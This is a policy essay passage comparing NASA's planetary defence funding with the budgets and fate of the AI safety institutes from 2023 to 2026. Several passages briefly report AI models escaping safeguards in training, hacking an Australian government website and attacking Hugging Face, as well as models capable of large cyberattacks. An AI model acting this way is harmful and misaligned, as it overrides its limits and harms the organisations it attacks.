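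Congress set a much harder target in 2005. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act added warning of asteroid impacts to NASA's legal duties and told the agency to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. (Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that pass fairly close to the Earth's orbit.) Congress provided no money for this work. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that NASA would miss the deadline for lack of resources.

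NASA missed the 90% target by a wide margin. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that 45% of the objects had been found by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s. It will probably take longer, because the remaining objects are harder to spot.

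These percentages are uncertain because NASA has to estimate the total number of asteroids from the parts of the sky it has searched. The auditors' 2014 report gave that year's share as about 10%, not 24%, presumably because it used a different estimate of the total.

### What the money followed

Casey Dreier works on space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. Dreier compiled the table's figures for 2008 to 2019 in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). The later figures come from the auditors and from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

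| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget ($ million) | Events and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | About 4 a year | New target in law from December 2005 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 7.8 | White House had asked for 20.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2013 | 20.5 | Meteor explodes over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
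| 2015 | 40 | First budget drafted after Chelyabinsk |
| 2016 | 50 | NASA opens its Planetary Defense Coordination Office |
| 2017 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test, DART |
| 2018 | 76 | |
| 2019 | 157 | NASA formally proposes DART |
| 2020–2022 | About 150 a year (2019 plan) | DART launches in 2021 |
| 2023 | 135.5 | DART has hit its asteroid; a new space telescope is short of money |
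| 2024 | 296.7 | Construction of the telescope, NEO Surveyor |
| 2026 | 304.2 (request) | |
| 2027 | 346.3 (2025 projection) | |
| 2028 | 81.0 (2025 projection) | Telescope due to launch by June |

The auditors put the 2011 budget at about $20 million, close to what the White House had requested. The 2005 law did not bring the money. Dreier points out that for five years after it passed, NASA spent less on the search than on travel for headquarters staff.

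The first big increase in funding came when plans for astronauts changed. In 2009 a committee reviewing human spaceflight suggested a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. Early in 2010 the White House cancelled the planned return to the Moon and proposed to spend five times as much on looking for asteroids, partly because astronauts might go to one. In the 2014 budget NASA asked to double the amount again. By then it wanted to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study, so it first had to find a suitable one.

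Neither mission happened, but the asteroid survey kept its larger budget. Its funding had risen because a related programme needed the survey, and it stayed at the higher level after that need ended. This is a ratchet like the one Peacock and Wiseman described, except that theirs began with wars.

The next increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), an attempt to change an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Congress began funding the mission in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks the likely reason was jobs at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART. The laboratory was finishing a probe to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission to follow it.

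In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. NASA had defined success as changing Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. Telescope measurements showed that the impact shortened it by about 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes.

Most of the money since then has gone to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat asteroids give off. Many asteroids reflect little sunlight, and telescopes on the ground cannot search close to the Sun. An earlier version competed unsuccessfully for years against planetary exploration missions. For 2023 the project needed $174.2 million. The White House asked for $39.9 million, and a House committee voted to add $55 million, according to the National Space Society, an advocacy group. The project received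 $90 million. NASA then moved the latest launch date from 2026 to June 2028 and raised the estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Early estimates for spacecraft are often too low, so the delay may not account for the whole increase, but the auditors blame funding constraints for it. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* described the programme's hold on its new money as "tenuous".

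Apart from the two spacecraft, NASA's funding for the asteroid search has barely changed in ten years before inflation. Observing asteroids, mostly with telescopes on the ground, cost about $40.5 million in 2014 and $41.0 million in 2024, a fall of roughly a quarter after inflation. Over the same period, the number of large near-Earth objects that astronomers found each year fell from nearly 500 to about 400.

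### Near misses as triggers

An obvious objection is that near misses prompted this funding. A comet struck Jupiter shortly before Congress first asked for a survey, and the Chelyabinsk meteor injured more than 1,000 people shortly before the budget doubled. SpacePolicyOnline says the meteor "galvanized interest" in the threat.

The dates do not support the idea that the Chelyabinsk meteor caused funding for planetary defence to rise. The meteor exploded on 15 February 2013, when the White House had already settled its request for 2014, according to Dreier. Congress voted on that request afterwards, so the explosion could have helped it pass, but Congress had given NASA everything it requested for planetary defence in 2012 and 2013. The clearest test is the 2015 budget, the first that officials drafted after the explosion, which did not grow.

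Chelyabinsk may have had a slower effect. The auditors used it as their main example in 2014, when they criticised NASA for running a growing programme through one manager with no dedicated staff. The manager both chose which proposals to recommend and oversaw the resulting grants. One observatory received a five-year grant of $6.5 million although its ability to detect asteroids had fallen steeply. NASA officials later cited the auditors' recommendations as the reason for creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016.

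The objection is stronger for the targets. Within two weeks of the Jupiter impacts, the House committee asked for a survey, though the proposal it adopted was two years old. In December 2004 astronomers briefly gave the asteroid Apophis a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, and Congress passed the Survey Act a year later. Both cases fit Birkland's finding that an event changes policy when specialists already have a proposal to promote. The Jupiter impacts, at least, probably made it easier to set a goal, but the large sums came years later and for other reasons. Planetary defence is therefore weak evidence that governments will pay for protection out of foresight alone, but better evidence that a programme can keep its gains when nothing happens for a decade.

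### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid first estimated to be 40 to 90 metres wide. Calculations showed it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In January 2025 the probability of impact passed 1%, the level at which NASA's rules require officials to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies. NASA also informed the United Nations through an international network of astronomers. On 18 February NASA put the chance at 3.1%, higher than for any other asteroid of that size on record. Within about a week, new observations had cut the chance almost to zero.

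In a false alarm, the estimated chance of impact normally rises before it collapses. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a long, thin strip of space on the day. Suppose the strip is 1.27 million kilometres long and the Earth, 12,700 kilometres wide, lies across it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations may shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth still lies across it, the chance rises to 3%. Once the strip is too short to reach the Earth, the chance falls to nearly nothing.

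NASA handled the alert with procedures it had developed in the quiet years. In 2014 it had no official procedure for warning anyone about a possible impact. It adopted the 1% rule in a 2017 policy, and by 2025 it had held five joint exercises with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The alert was a fair test of the warning system, although nobody had to decide whether to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city.

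In May 2025 a House subcommittee also held a hearing on NASA's planetary defence, including its progress towards the 140-metre target, as Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* describes. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* connected the hearing with the recent fuss over 2024 YR4 and reported that most of the discussion was about NEO Surveyor. Members also worried about the Trump administration's plan to cut NASA's science programmes by 47%.

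Planetary defence was spared the cuts in the detailed budget, published at the end of that month. NASA requested $304.2 million for it, 2.5% more than in 2024. The alert probably doesn't explain the increase, because NASA also asked for 37% more for Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan that has nothing to do with protecting the Earth. Dragonfly and the spacecraft that takes up most of the planetary defence budget were both well into development, and cancelling them would have wasted most of the money already spent. NASA proposed to cut the rest of the planetary defence budget, which pays for the search, from $41.0 million to $38.0 million. If fear of asteroids had driven the request, that part should have grown.

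### Why the programme lasted

The legal target mattered more after NASA missed it than before, because auditors and legislators could return to it every few years as a measure of failure. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the survey, and in 2022 NASA committed to the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress passed a law that year telling NASA to prioritize the telescope and to report annually until the survey reaches 90%. Everyone can agree that finding 45% of the objects falls short of that target, even though the total number is uncertain, whereas DARPA's managers and researchers in the 1970s could not agree on whether their speech program had met its goals.

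Counting known objects also helps with the problem Sands described, that successful prevention leaves nothing to see. Astronomers knew of fewer than 500 near-Earth objects in 1998 and more than 38,000 by April 2025, so NASA could show progress in years when no asteroid came near. After an alarm, published impact probabilities let anyone see how large the danger was and why it disappeared. This may keep people from treating an escape as proof of safety, as participants in the hurricane experiments did.

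Another advantage is that the results last. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit well, they can often predict its path for a century with only occasional checks. In the earlier model's terms, the catalogue has a low decay rate. NASA found most of the objects over 1 kilometre on about $4 million a year, and a few more years of low funding would not have undone the work. Malaria, by contrast, returned soon after spraying stopped.

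The small budget helped the programme survive but also kept it weak. In the 2000s the search cost about 0.02% of NASA's budget, and even in 2024 planetary defence took only 1.2%. Cutting such a small programme would have saved NASA little, but its size also meant that few senior people had to care whether it met its target.

Planetary defence also produces science that interests astronomers, but this helped it less than one might expect. The auditors found that scientists inside and outside NASA tended to favour exploration over work with a practical purpose, which put planetary defence at a disadvantage. Science helped more by providing used equipment. In 2013 NASA reactivated a space telescope it had built to look for dim stars and faint galaxies, and used it to find 215 near-Earth objects before retiring it in 2024.

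No industry wants the search for asteroids to stop. Surveying the sky imposes no rules on companies, and several earn money from it, including SpaceX, which has a launch contract worth about $100 million. In Coffee's account of finance, banks lobby against rules once public anger cools, but planetary defence faces no equivalent lobby. The closest it has to opponents are scientists competing for the same money. This lack of organised opposition probably matters a good deal, because planetary defence went through years of official indifference, when a determined lobby might have ended it. It is hard to judge how much it matters, though, because no comparable asteroid programme has faced such opposition.

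Public support has not depended on a recent scare either. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General, six in ten Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

### Thin staff, old telescopes and a deadline in 2029

Planetary defence's staff has grown much less than its budget. In 2014 one official ran the programme. In May 2025 the budget was about seven times as large, but the coordination office still had only one full-time civil servant, with a contractor and part-time help bringing the total to about three full-time jobs. In 2023 NASA's policy office drafted a critical review of these arrangements but never released it, because its staff expected senior managers to object. NASA closed the policy office in March 2025. The coordination office also drew up a reform plan in 2023, but nobody had acted on it by January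 2025.

NASA's survey instruments are more than 21 years old on average, and staff at one of the main observatories, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, told the auditors that many of their small team might soon retire. In 2020 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, one of the two main radars for studying asteroids, collapsed after poor maintenance. The other, at Goldstone in California, is due to be out of service for repairs from 2026 to 2028. Laboratories, contractors and members of Congress push for new telescopes, but few people push for replacement cameras or trainees.

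NEO Surveyor looks fairly secure. It passed its final design review in February 2025, although a month later it had no spare money left for unexpected problems. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the White House kept funding it while proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 46%. The request for planetary science was $1.875 billion, down 26%, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). That review could not compare smaller programmes with earlier years because NASA had not published the figures. In May a congressional committee set aside $283.7 million for the telescope to keep its launch on schedule, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. If NEO Surveyor launches by June 2028, it should help NASA reach the 90% target between about 2038 and 2040, some twenty years late.

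NASA's 2025 projections show the planetary defence budget falling by 77% in 2028, from $346.3 million to $81.0 million. Most of the drop reflects the end of construction, and $81 million would still be twice the 2014 budget before adjusting for inflation. But the auditors warned that NASA has no mission planned to follow the telescope. Scientists have asked for a spacecraft that could quickly inspect a threatening asteroid, and for further deflection tests. Without a new mission, the laboratories and companies that supported the larger budget will have less reason to defend it.

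Planetary defence will have its next chance to win attention in April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis, about 370 metres wide, will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth, closer than many communications satellites. An asteroid of this size comes this close only about once every 7,500 years. Astronomers have ruled out an impact for at least a century, and people in Europe, Africa and western Asia should be able to see Apophis without a telescope. NASA had planned to send OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already in space, to meet the asteroid in June 2029 and study how the encounter had changed it. In May 2025, three months after the alarm over 2024 YR4 ended, NASA proposed a budget that would cancel the mission. Congress rejected most of the cuts in that budget, but the White House proposed very similar ones for 2027.

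## AI safety institutes and regulators from 2023 to 2026

The oldest AI safety institutes have only three years of budgets, compared with more than twenty for planetary defence, but those three include a fairly calm year, 2025, and a very alarming one, 2026. If AI followed the panic-neglect cycle, governments would have let their institutes decline in 2025 and rushed to strengthen them in 2026. The British government announced more money for its institute in both years. The American government kept its institute's budget about the same throughout, and by the end of 2026 the institute had lost three directors and changed its name twice.

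### Institutes founded on warnings

Governments founded the institutes in response to warnings, before any AI disaster had happened. ChatGPT had shown politicians what the technology could do. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

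In spring 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It also promised to keep the institute's funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it needed the money and later spending reviews agreed.

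The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in the same month, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department put it inside NIST, the standards agency that had once run DARPA's speech tests. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024, and in August of that year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models.

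In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and by the end of the year the two institutes were testing models together before release. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, had founded the British institute, and the Labour ministers who took office in July 2024 kept it.

### Two paths through 2025

Governments had become less worried by February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The American vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to call for less regulation, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed its declaration. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, described a wider shift away from AI safety.

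Days later the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on social problems such as bias and disinformation. In June the government's spending review set aside £240 million for the institute over several years, even though the new name had suggested a retreat. That would last about three and a half years at the institute's own figure for its funding, about £66 million a year. The institute had more than 100 technical staff, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends in AI capabilities that drew on its tests of more than 30 models.

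The American institute came closer to disappearing. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving, and none of its staff went to the Paris summit. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its workforce. The plan targeted employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year in American agencies. Meyer pointed out that this included most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. Any agency founded in a hurry has this weakness for a year or two, since an incoming government can dismiss its staff more easily than those of an older agency.

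The institute survived under a new name. On 27 May the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that the government was "not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave the body largely the same duties as before. In early June Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

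Opinions differed on how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old mission continuing under a new name. The centre still tested models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies still took part voluntarily. But Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By March 2026, according to slides that NIST (2026) showed to its advisers, two of the centre's five areas of focus concerned the spread of American AI, one concerned competition with China, and two concerned security.

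### The American centre's directors and reports in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns to direct the centre. He held the post for four days. The White House had discovered that he was a former Anthropic researcher, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Accounts differ on whether officials dismissed Burns or asked him to resign, but he clearly did not leave because anyone had lost interest in AI.

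Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced him, then resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

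The centre was nevertheless active in the first half of the year. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The centre also evaluated DeepSeek's newest model, and NIST lists agreements with the non-profit OpenMined and with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing.

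On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The centre was to continue testing in private. The order, which President Trump had signed a week earlier, invited companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what the models could do in cyberattacks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's report, noted that some officials thought a new group was taking over work the centre already did.

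There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The order came after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and a detailed government report on such a model might help an attacker. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was not persuaded that the centre had to stop publishing altogether. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and deter businesses from using insecure Chinese models. In August, more members of Congress asked about the halt.

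The centre seems to have kept publishing about at least one Chinese model while withholding its findings on American ones. NIST's web page for the centre under its latest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report.

This resembles what happened to Canada's GPHIN network, where a new approval rule nearly stopped the alerts while the budget hardly changed. Such an order costs nothing, takes effect immediately, and does not show up in budget tables or counts of evaluations.

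The White House also took closer control of the centre. In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that officials planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

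*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, found in November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

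### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in 2024, in 2025 and again in 2026, so inflation has reduced what its budget can buy. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 law tells NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of it on the centre, so NIST could spend less than that on the centre. Congress gave NIST as a whole $492 million more than Trump had requested, so it was not hostile to the agency.

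The centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, therefore puts the centre's real budget in 2026 at about $15 million. IFP estimates that each technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. NASA spent almost 30 times that amount on planetary defence in 2024.

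Almost everyone who has looked at the centre's budget has proposed a larger one.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Congress, 2024 to 2026 | 10 |
| House bill to give the centre a basis in law | 20 |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version of the centre | 26 |
| White House request for 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's estimate for all the work the administration has assigned | 84 |
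| Jay Obernolte, Republican sponsor of the House bill | "closer to 100" |

IFP, which wants a stronger centre, calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending that the British institute receives. This estimate should be treated with caution, because the British institute receives £66 million out of total public spending of about £1.3 trillion, and the same share in the United States would be nearer $350 million. That is still 35 times what Congress provides. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

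Even some groups that worry about catastrophic risk now ask for funding on grounds other than safety. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked the House committee that allocates spending to increase CAISI's funding. They based the request mainly on innovation, competitiveness and America's lead in technology, and the text of their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, never used the word "safety".

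The summer's alarm increased support for the centre but not its budget. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte said at the same hearing that the attack showed how urgent the centre's work was. But a month earlier he had withdrawn his own amendment to raise the figure in his bill to $100 million, because he thought nobody yet knew what the centre would need. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment.

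Lofgren may soon have more influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reported that Lofgren was expected to lead the House Science Committee. More than two dozen members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to investigate AI incidents for Congress as they happen.

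None of this had reached the centre by early December. The new Congress does not meet until January, and the old one had not agreed on a budget for 2027. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on federal spending, reported that Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate's spending committee, wanted a temporary extension into early 2027 so that her party could negotiate once it held the majority. Temporary extensions usually keep agencies' funding at the previous year's level, which would give the centre $10 million again. Congress can raise that sum, but the president will still decide who runs the centre and what it may publish.

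### New British money after the incidents

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget. The announcement gave no time period for the funding. If it were spread evenly over three years, the institute's budget would rise by £40 million a year, or about 60%.

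The institute's money was part of a package that the trade association techUK put at more than £600 million. The government also promised £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems, and £60 million for other cyber defences. With the institute's money, these come to £415 million, roughly two-thirds of the package. Most of the rest went to British AI companies, chip design, and research on jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so that part of the British effort depends on companies whose products the institute tests.

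Incidents earlier in the year probably helped prompt the new funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, described several as background to the announcement. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website that held health statistics. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use.

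The PHP emergency came too late to explain much, because officials must have settled most of a £600 million package before the last two days. The earlier incidents are a more likely explanation, though the Treasury named none of them and gave economic growth as a reason alongside security. The government had funded the institute generously in 2025, before any such incidents had occurred. The incidents may therefore have affected the amount and timing of the funding more than the decision to support the institute.

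### The EU AI Office and the smaller institutes

Governments elsewhere set up similar bodies, mostly on a scale closer to the American centre's than to the British institute's.

| Body | Start | Size or funding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | 140 staff planned, more than 125 by 2025 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Roughly 20 to 30 staff at first |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for the university centre that became the institute |
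| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Work shared among universities and other existing bodies |

Canada's institute receives about C$10 million (US$7 million) a year. The American centre's regular budget is only a little larger, even though most of the companies it tests are American.

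The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can enforce binding rules on the developers of advanced models. The others test, advise and write guidance. In July 2025, midway through the calm year, the office published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. The office had little choice about the timing because the EU's AI Act had already set the month when companies' duties would begin. Elsewhere, ministers could postpone an institute's work without breaking a law.

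In November 2024 the American government brought ten of these bodies and their governments, not including India's, together in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By the end of 2025 the British institute and the American centre had also removed "safety" from their names.

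### How well the panic-neglect cycle fits

| Year | Public alarm | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | High | £100 million taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department founds the AI Safety Institute |
| 2024 | Lower | New government keeps the institute | First $10 million, testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2025 | Low | New name, £240 million over several years | $10 million and part of a loan, director leaves, new name |
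| 2026 | Very high | Further £120 million | $10 million and the rest of the loan, two more directors leave, most publication stops, another new name |

Neither country's budget followed the expected pattern. British funding held up in the calm year and then grew, which suggests that funding does not fall back once it has been raised. But the spending review covered several years, and ministers have not yet had to defend the institute in a budget round after a long quiet spell. One calm year is also a weak test, since local officials in the Huai River Basin kept paying for malaria control for several years after cases had become rare.

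American funding stayed flat in both years. This fits Downs's theory fairly well, because he expected agencies founded in a burst of enthusiasm to persist with too little money. The lack of extra money after the alarm of 2026 is more surprising, but timing explains some of it. Congress settled the 2026 budget in January, before the summer's incidents, and the White House wrote its $27 million request for 2027 before Anthropic announced Mythos. Peters and Hogwood found that government activity often peaks later than public concern, so funding may still rise.

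But the administration did not need to wait for Congress to enlarge the centre. IFP noted that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account, and that the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off needs. Ten million dollars would be about 1% of the research account. There is no public sign that officials used either source to do so.

The American government as a whole may have gained capacity even though its safety institute has lost influence. The June order gave new work to the National Security Agency and the Treasury, and an intelligence agency with thousands of technical staff may well be better at judging cyberattacks than a small office in a standards agency. Outsiders cannot tell whether capacity has grown, because the results are classified.

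Jones and Baumgartner's warning about renewed attention best explains the American case, and it also fitted the order to remake the American nuclear regulator. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept much the same duties. In 2026, when the White House began to take AI risk seriously, the centre lost two directors and largely stopped speaking publicly.

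The American government has also faced one test of how it performs in an emergency. According to IFP, it was largely unprepared in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could carry out large cyberattacks. The White House put together a task force in a few days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the banks, but weeks later the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP was arguing for a larger centre, which may have influenced its account. Even so, the improvisation is a bad sign, because the government had been warned for more than a year and had an office whose job was to see this coming.

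### Other explanations

In the United States, the change of president explains most of what happened in 2025. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI safety, on which the institute rested, and he rescinded it soon after returning to office. His officials saw the institute as part of Biden's programme. But a change of government does not always have this effect. In Britain, Labour inherited the institute that Sunak, a Conservative, had founded, and gave it more money. Sunak had presented it as a national scientific project, and it did not conflict with Labour's plans for AI.

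Rivalry with China probably helped the American centre to survive, but it also changed the centre's work. An office that finds security flaws in DeepSeek's models is useful to politicians who dislike regulation, and both Lutnick and Budd defended the centre partly on those grounds. The rivalry may also be why the assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared after the halt. An office that exists to compare American models with Chinese ones has less reason to publish bad news about the American ones.

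Industry pressure is harder to trace. OpenAI asked the government in June 2026 to strengthen the centre, and the business software company Workday and a software trade association signed the April letter. This differs from Coffee's account of finance, which suggests that AI companies would work against the centre once public attention faded. Companies have little to fear from a body that cannot fine them or block a release, and a government test may reassure their customers. They had more to lose from the June order, which asks for access to models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, but nobody has shown that a company's objections shortened it. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) lists the administration's susceptibility to outside interests among the causes of weak oversight, together with cuts to agencies and contradictory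 aims.

Talk of an AI slowdown probably contributed little to these changes. Both governments made them between February and June 2025, before the disappointment over GPT-5, and cited security and innovation as their reasons.

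## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI safety institutes are so young that forecasts of how they would fare in a long lull have to draw on other fields. The comparison needs a shared cause, not just a resemblance. Malaria control and asteroid surveys have little in common with AI, but they are still informative if whatever weakened or protected them also acts on an AI institute. The forecast fails if some feature of AI cancels or reverses that cause. It can also fail if people mostly remember agencies whose neglect ended in disaster, because they will then overestimate how often neglect does harm.

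### What AI institutes share with older agencies

The problem Sands describes, that successful prevention is invisible, applies fully to AI. If testers find a dangerous flaw before release and the developer fixes it, the public sees an ordinary product launch. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Astronomers can publish a list of asteroids that grows every year, but the American centre had to pause its public reports after completing more than 40 evaluations.

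AI institutes also depend on a few politicians. Malaria came back to Zanzibar after one president suspended spraying, and the American institute lost its original basis when one president rescinded another's order. A deliberate slowdown would need the support of the same few people. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

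Losing staff is probably a greater danger in AI than in the older fields. Most of Yongcheng's malaria workers left after their budget had gone, but AI specialists can leave while the budget holds, because companies pay more. The American centre can afford fewer than 30 specialists, so five resignations would remove more than a sixth of them.

### Existing models keep spreading

When malaria control lapses, the disease returns to roughly its old level, but AI has no such natural level. If new models stopped improving, companies, criminals and governments would go on finding uses for the existing ones. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy even if developers chose to stop building more powerful ones tomorrow.

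AI use still has a lot of room to grow. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a Stanford survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. In almost every part, fewer than 10% used AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis estimated that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025. If that share rose to nearly a quarter without any better models, a fault in a popular model would affect far more people.

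The National welcomes a slowdown because companies would have time to reorganise work around AI. It cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, and attributes this to the way companies organise work. The tools may instead have been poor. Either way, people get better at using a technology after it stops changing, including people who want to misuse it.

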